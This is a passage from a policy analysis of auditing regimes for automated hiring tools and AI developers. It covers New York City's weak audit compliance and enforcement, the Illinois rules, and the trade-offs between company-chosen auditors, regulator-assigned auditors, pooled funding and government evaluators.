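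The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Publishing such a low ratio would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish them.

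For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

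For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it did not clearly define the tools it covered or what made an auditor independent. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Even if real complaints failed to get through at the same rate, two complaints would imply only about eight attempts, so a better helpline would not have produced many more. Most applicants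 probably did not know that software had scored them badly, or that a law entitled them to know about it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not have been violations, but even if only half were, the department missed most of the violations.

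Illinois avoids some of these problems. Computing power and revenue are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relies on a score. The state will publish a list of registered large developers, which anyone can compare with the published audits. It will also receive each redacted report without waiting for a complaint. The accord names its six companies, but their board committees can receive the auditors' reports without anyone outside the company knowing what is in them.

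Illinois and New York City share a more basic weakness because both depend on officials having enough expertise to notice a poor audit. City staff missed problems in documents that were mostly simple ratios. Checking whether an auditor tested an AI model properly is much harder, and the Illinois law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

### Who should choose and pay

Who chooses the auditor and who pays are separate decisions. A government could let a company choose its auditor and have a common fund pay, or it could choose the auditor itself and bill the company.

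| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | High, if the company wants it | Weak | Good for an auditor the company trusts | Fast |
| Regulator assigns | Depends on the regulator's list | Strong, if the auditor can't seek other work from the company | Needs a legal right | Slower, unless the list is ready |
| Pooled fund pays | Can afford specialists | Improves little if the company still chooses | Needs a legal right | Depends on who chooses |
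| Government evaluators | Strong on secret threats, but salaries are low | No fee at stake, but exposed to politics | Strong if the law compels it | Depends on staff and on how early they see the model |

The best argument for letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors is that qualified people are scarce. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A company knows which specialists understand its systems, can hire them in weeks and may show them things it would hide from a stranger. Listed companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but those auditors follow detailed standards and the PCAOB inspects their work, while auditors of AI companies don't yet have comparable standards or inspections.

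If a regulator assigned auditors, they would lose their main reason to be lenient, since pleasing this year's client would not win them next year's contract. But random assignment from a list works only if every firm on the list is competent, and there may be few such firms. If only ten firms can do the work and each has advised half of the large developers, about five will be free of conflicts of interest for any one audit. The regulator could start by rejecting a company's chosen auditor when that auditor has a conflict, and move to full assignment as the list grows.

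A pooled fund lets auditors earn a proper fee without depending on one client. It can also pay for work that no company would order, such as having a second team repeat some of the first team's tests. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because its law charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering it. Adding a $5 million audit to that charge would cost any covered company less than 1% of its revenue. But a fund alone can't fix the incentives, because an auditor still has a reason to please a company that can replace it.

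Government evaluators are the best choice for some dangers. They can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and compare companies that would never share secrets with each other. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a voluntary framework from August 2026 that lets developers submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. That is early enough to affect the release, while an annual audit might come after several newer models have been released. But AI companies can outbid the government for staff, and officials may want good news about an industry they are promoting. The PCAOB's recent inspections of the largest audit firms raised similar doubts.

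The strongest arrangement would probably be for a regulator to assign the annual auditor and a levy on developers to pay for the audit. Government evaluators would also test the most dangerous abilities before release and repeat a random share of the auditor's tests. Companies could still hire their own experts for quick advice, but their reports would not count as the audit. The Gujarat experiment, which tested assignment, central payment and rechecks together, is the best evidence for this design, although an AI model's behaviour is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions. The proposal would also need a law, which takes time to pass.

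The six companies could make their first audits much more useful by each publishing the auditor's name and fee, any other business between the company and the auditor, the audit's scope, a completion date and a summary of the findings. Outsiders could then watch for signs of trouble, such as a scope that shrinks from one year to the next, a growing share of redacted pages, or a company that changes its auditor soon after a critical report.
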